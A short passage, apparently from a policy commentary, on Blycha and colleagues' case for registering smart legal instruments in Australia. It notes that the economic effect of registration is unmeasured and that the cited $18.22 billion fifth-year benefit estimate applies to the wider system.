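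Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet measured the economic effect of registration itself, so we don't know whether even a cheap register is worth having. They cite an estimate that Australian infrastructure for smart legal instruments (contracts and rules that software can apply) could bring $18.22 billion in benefits in its fifth year, but that figure covers the wider system.
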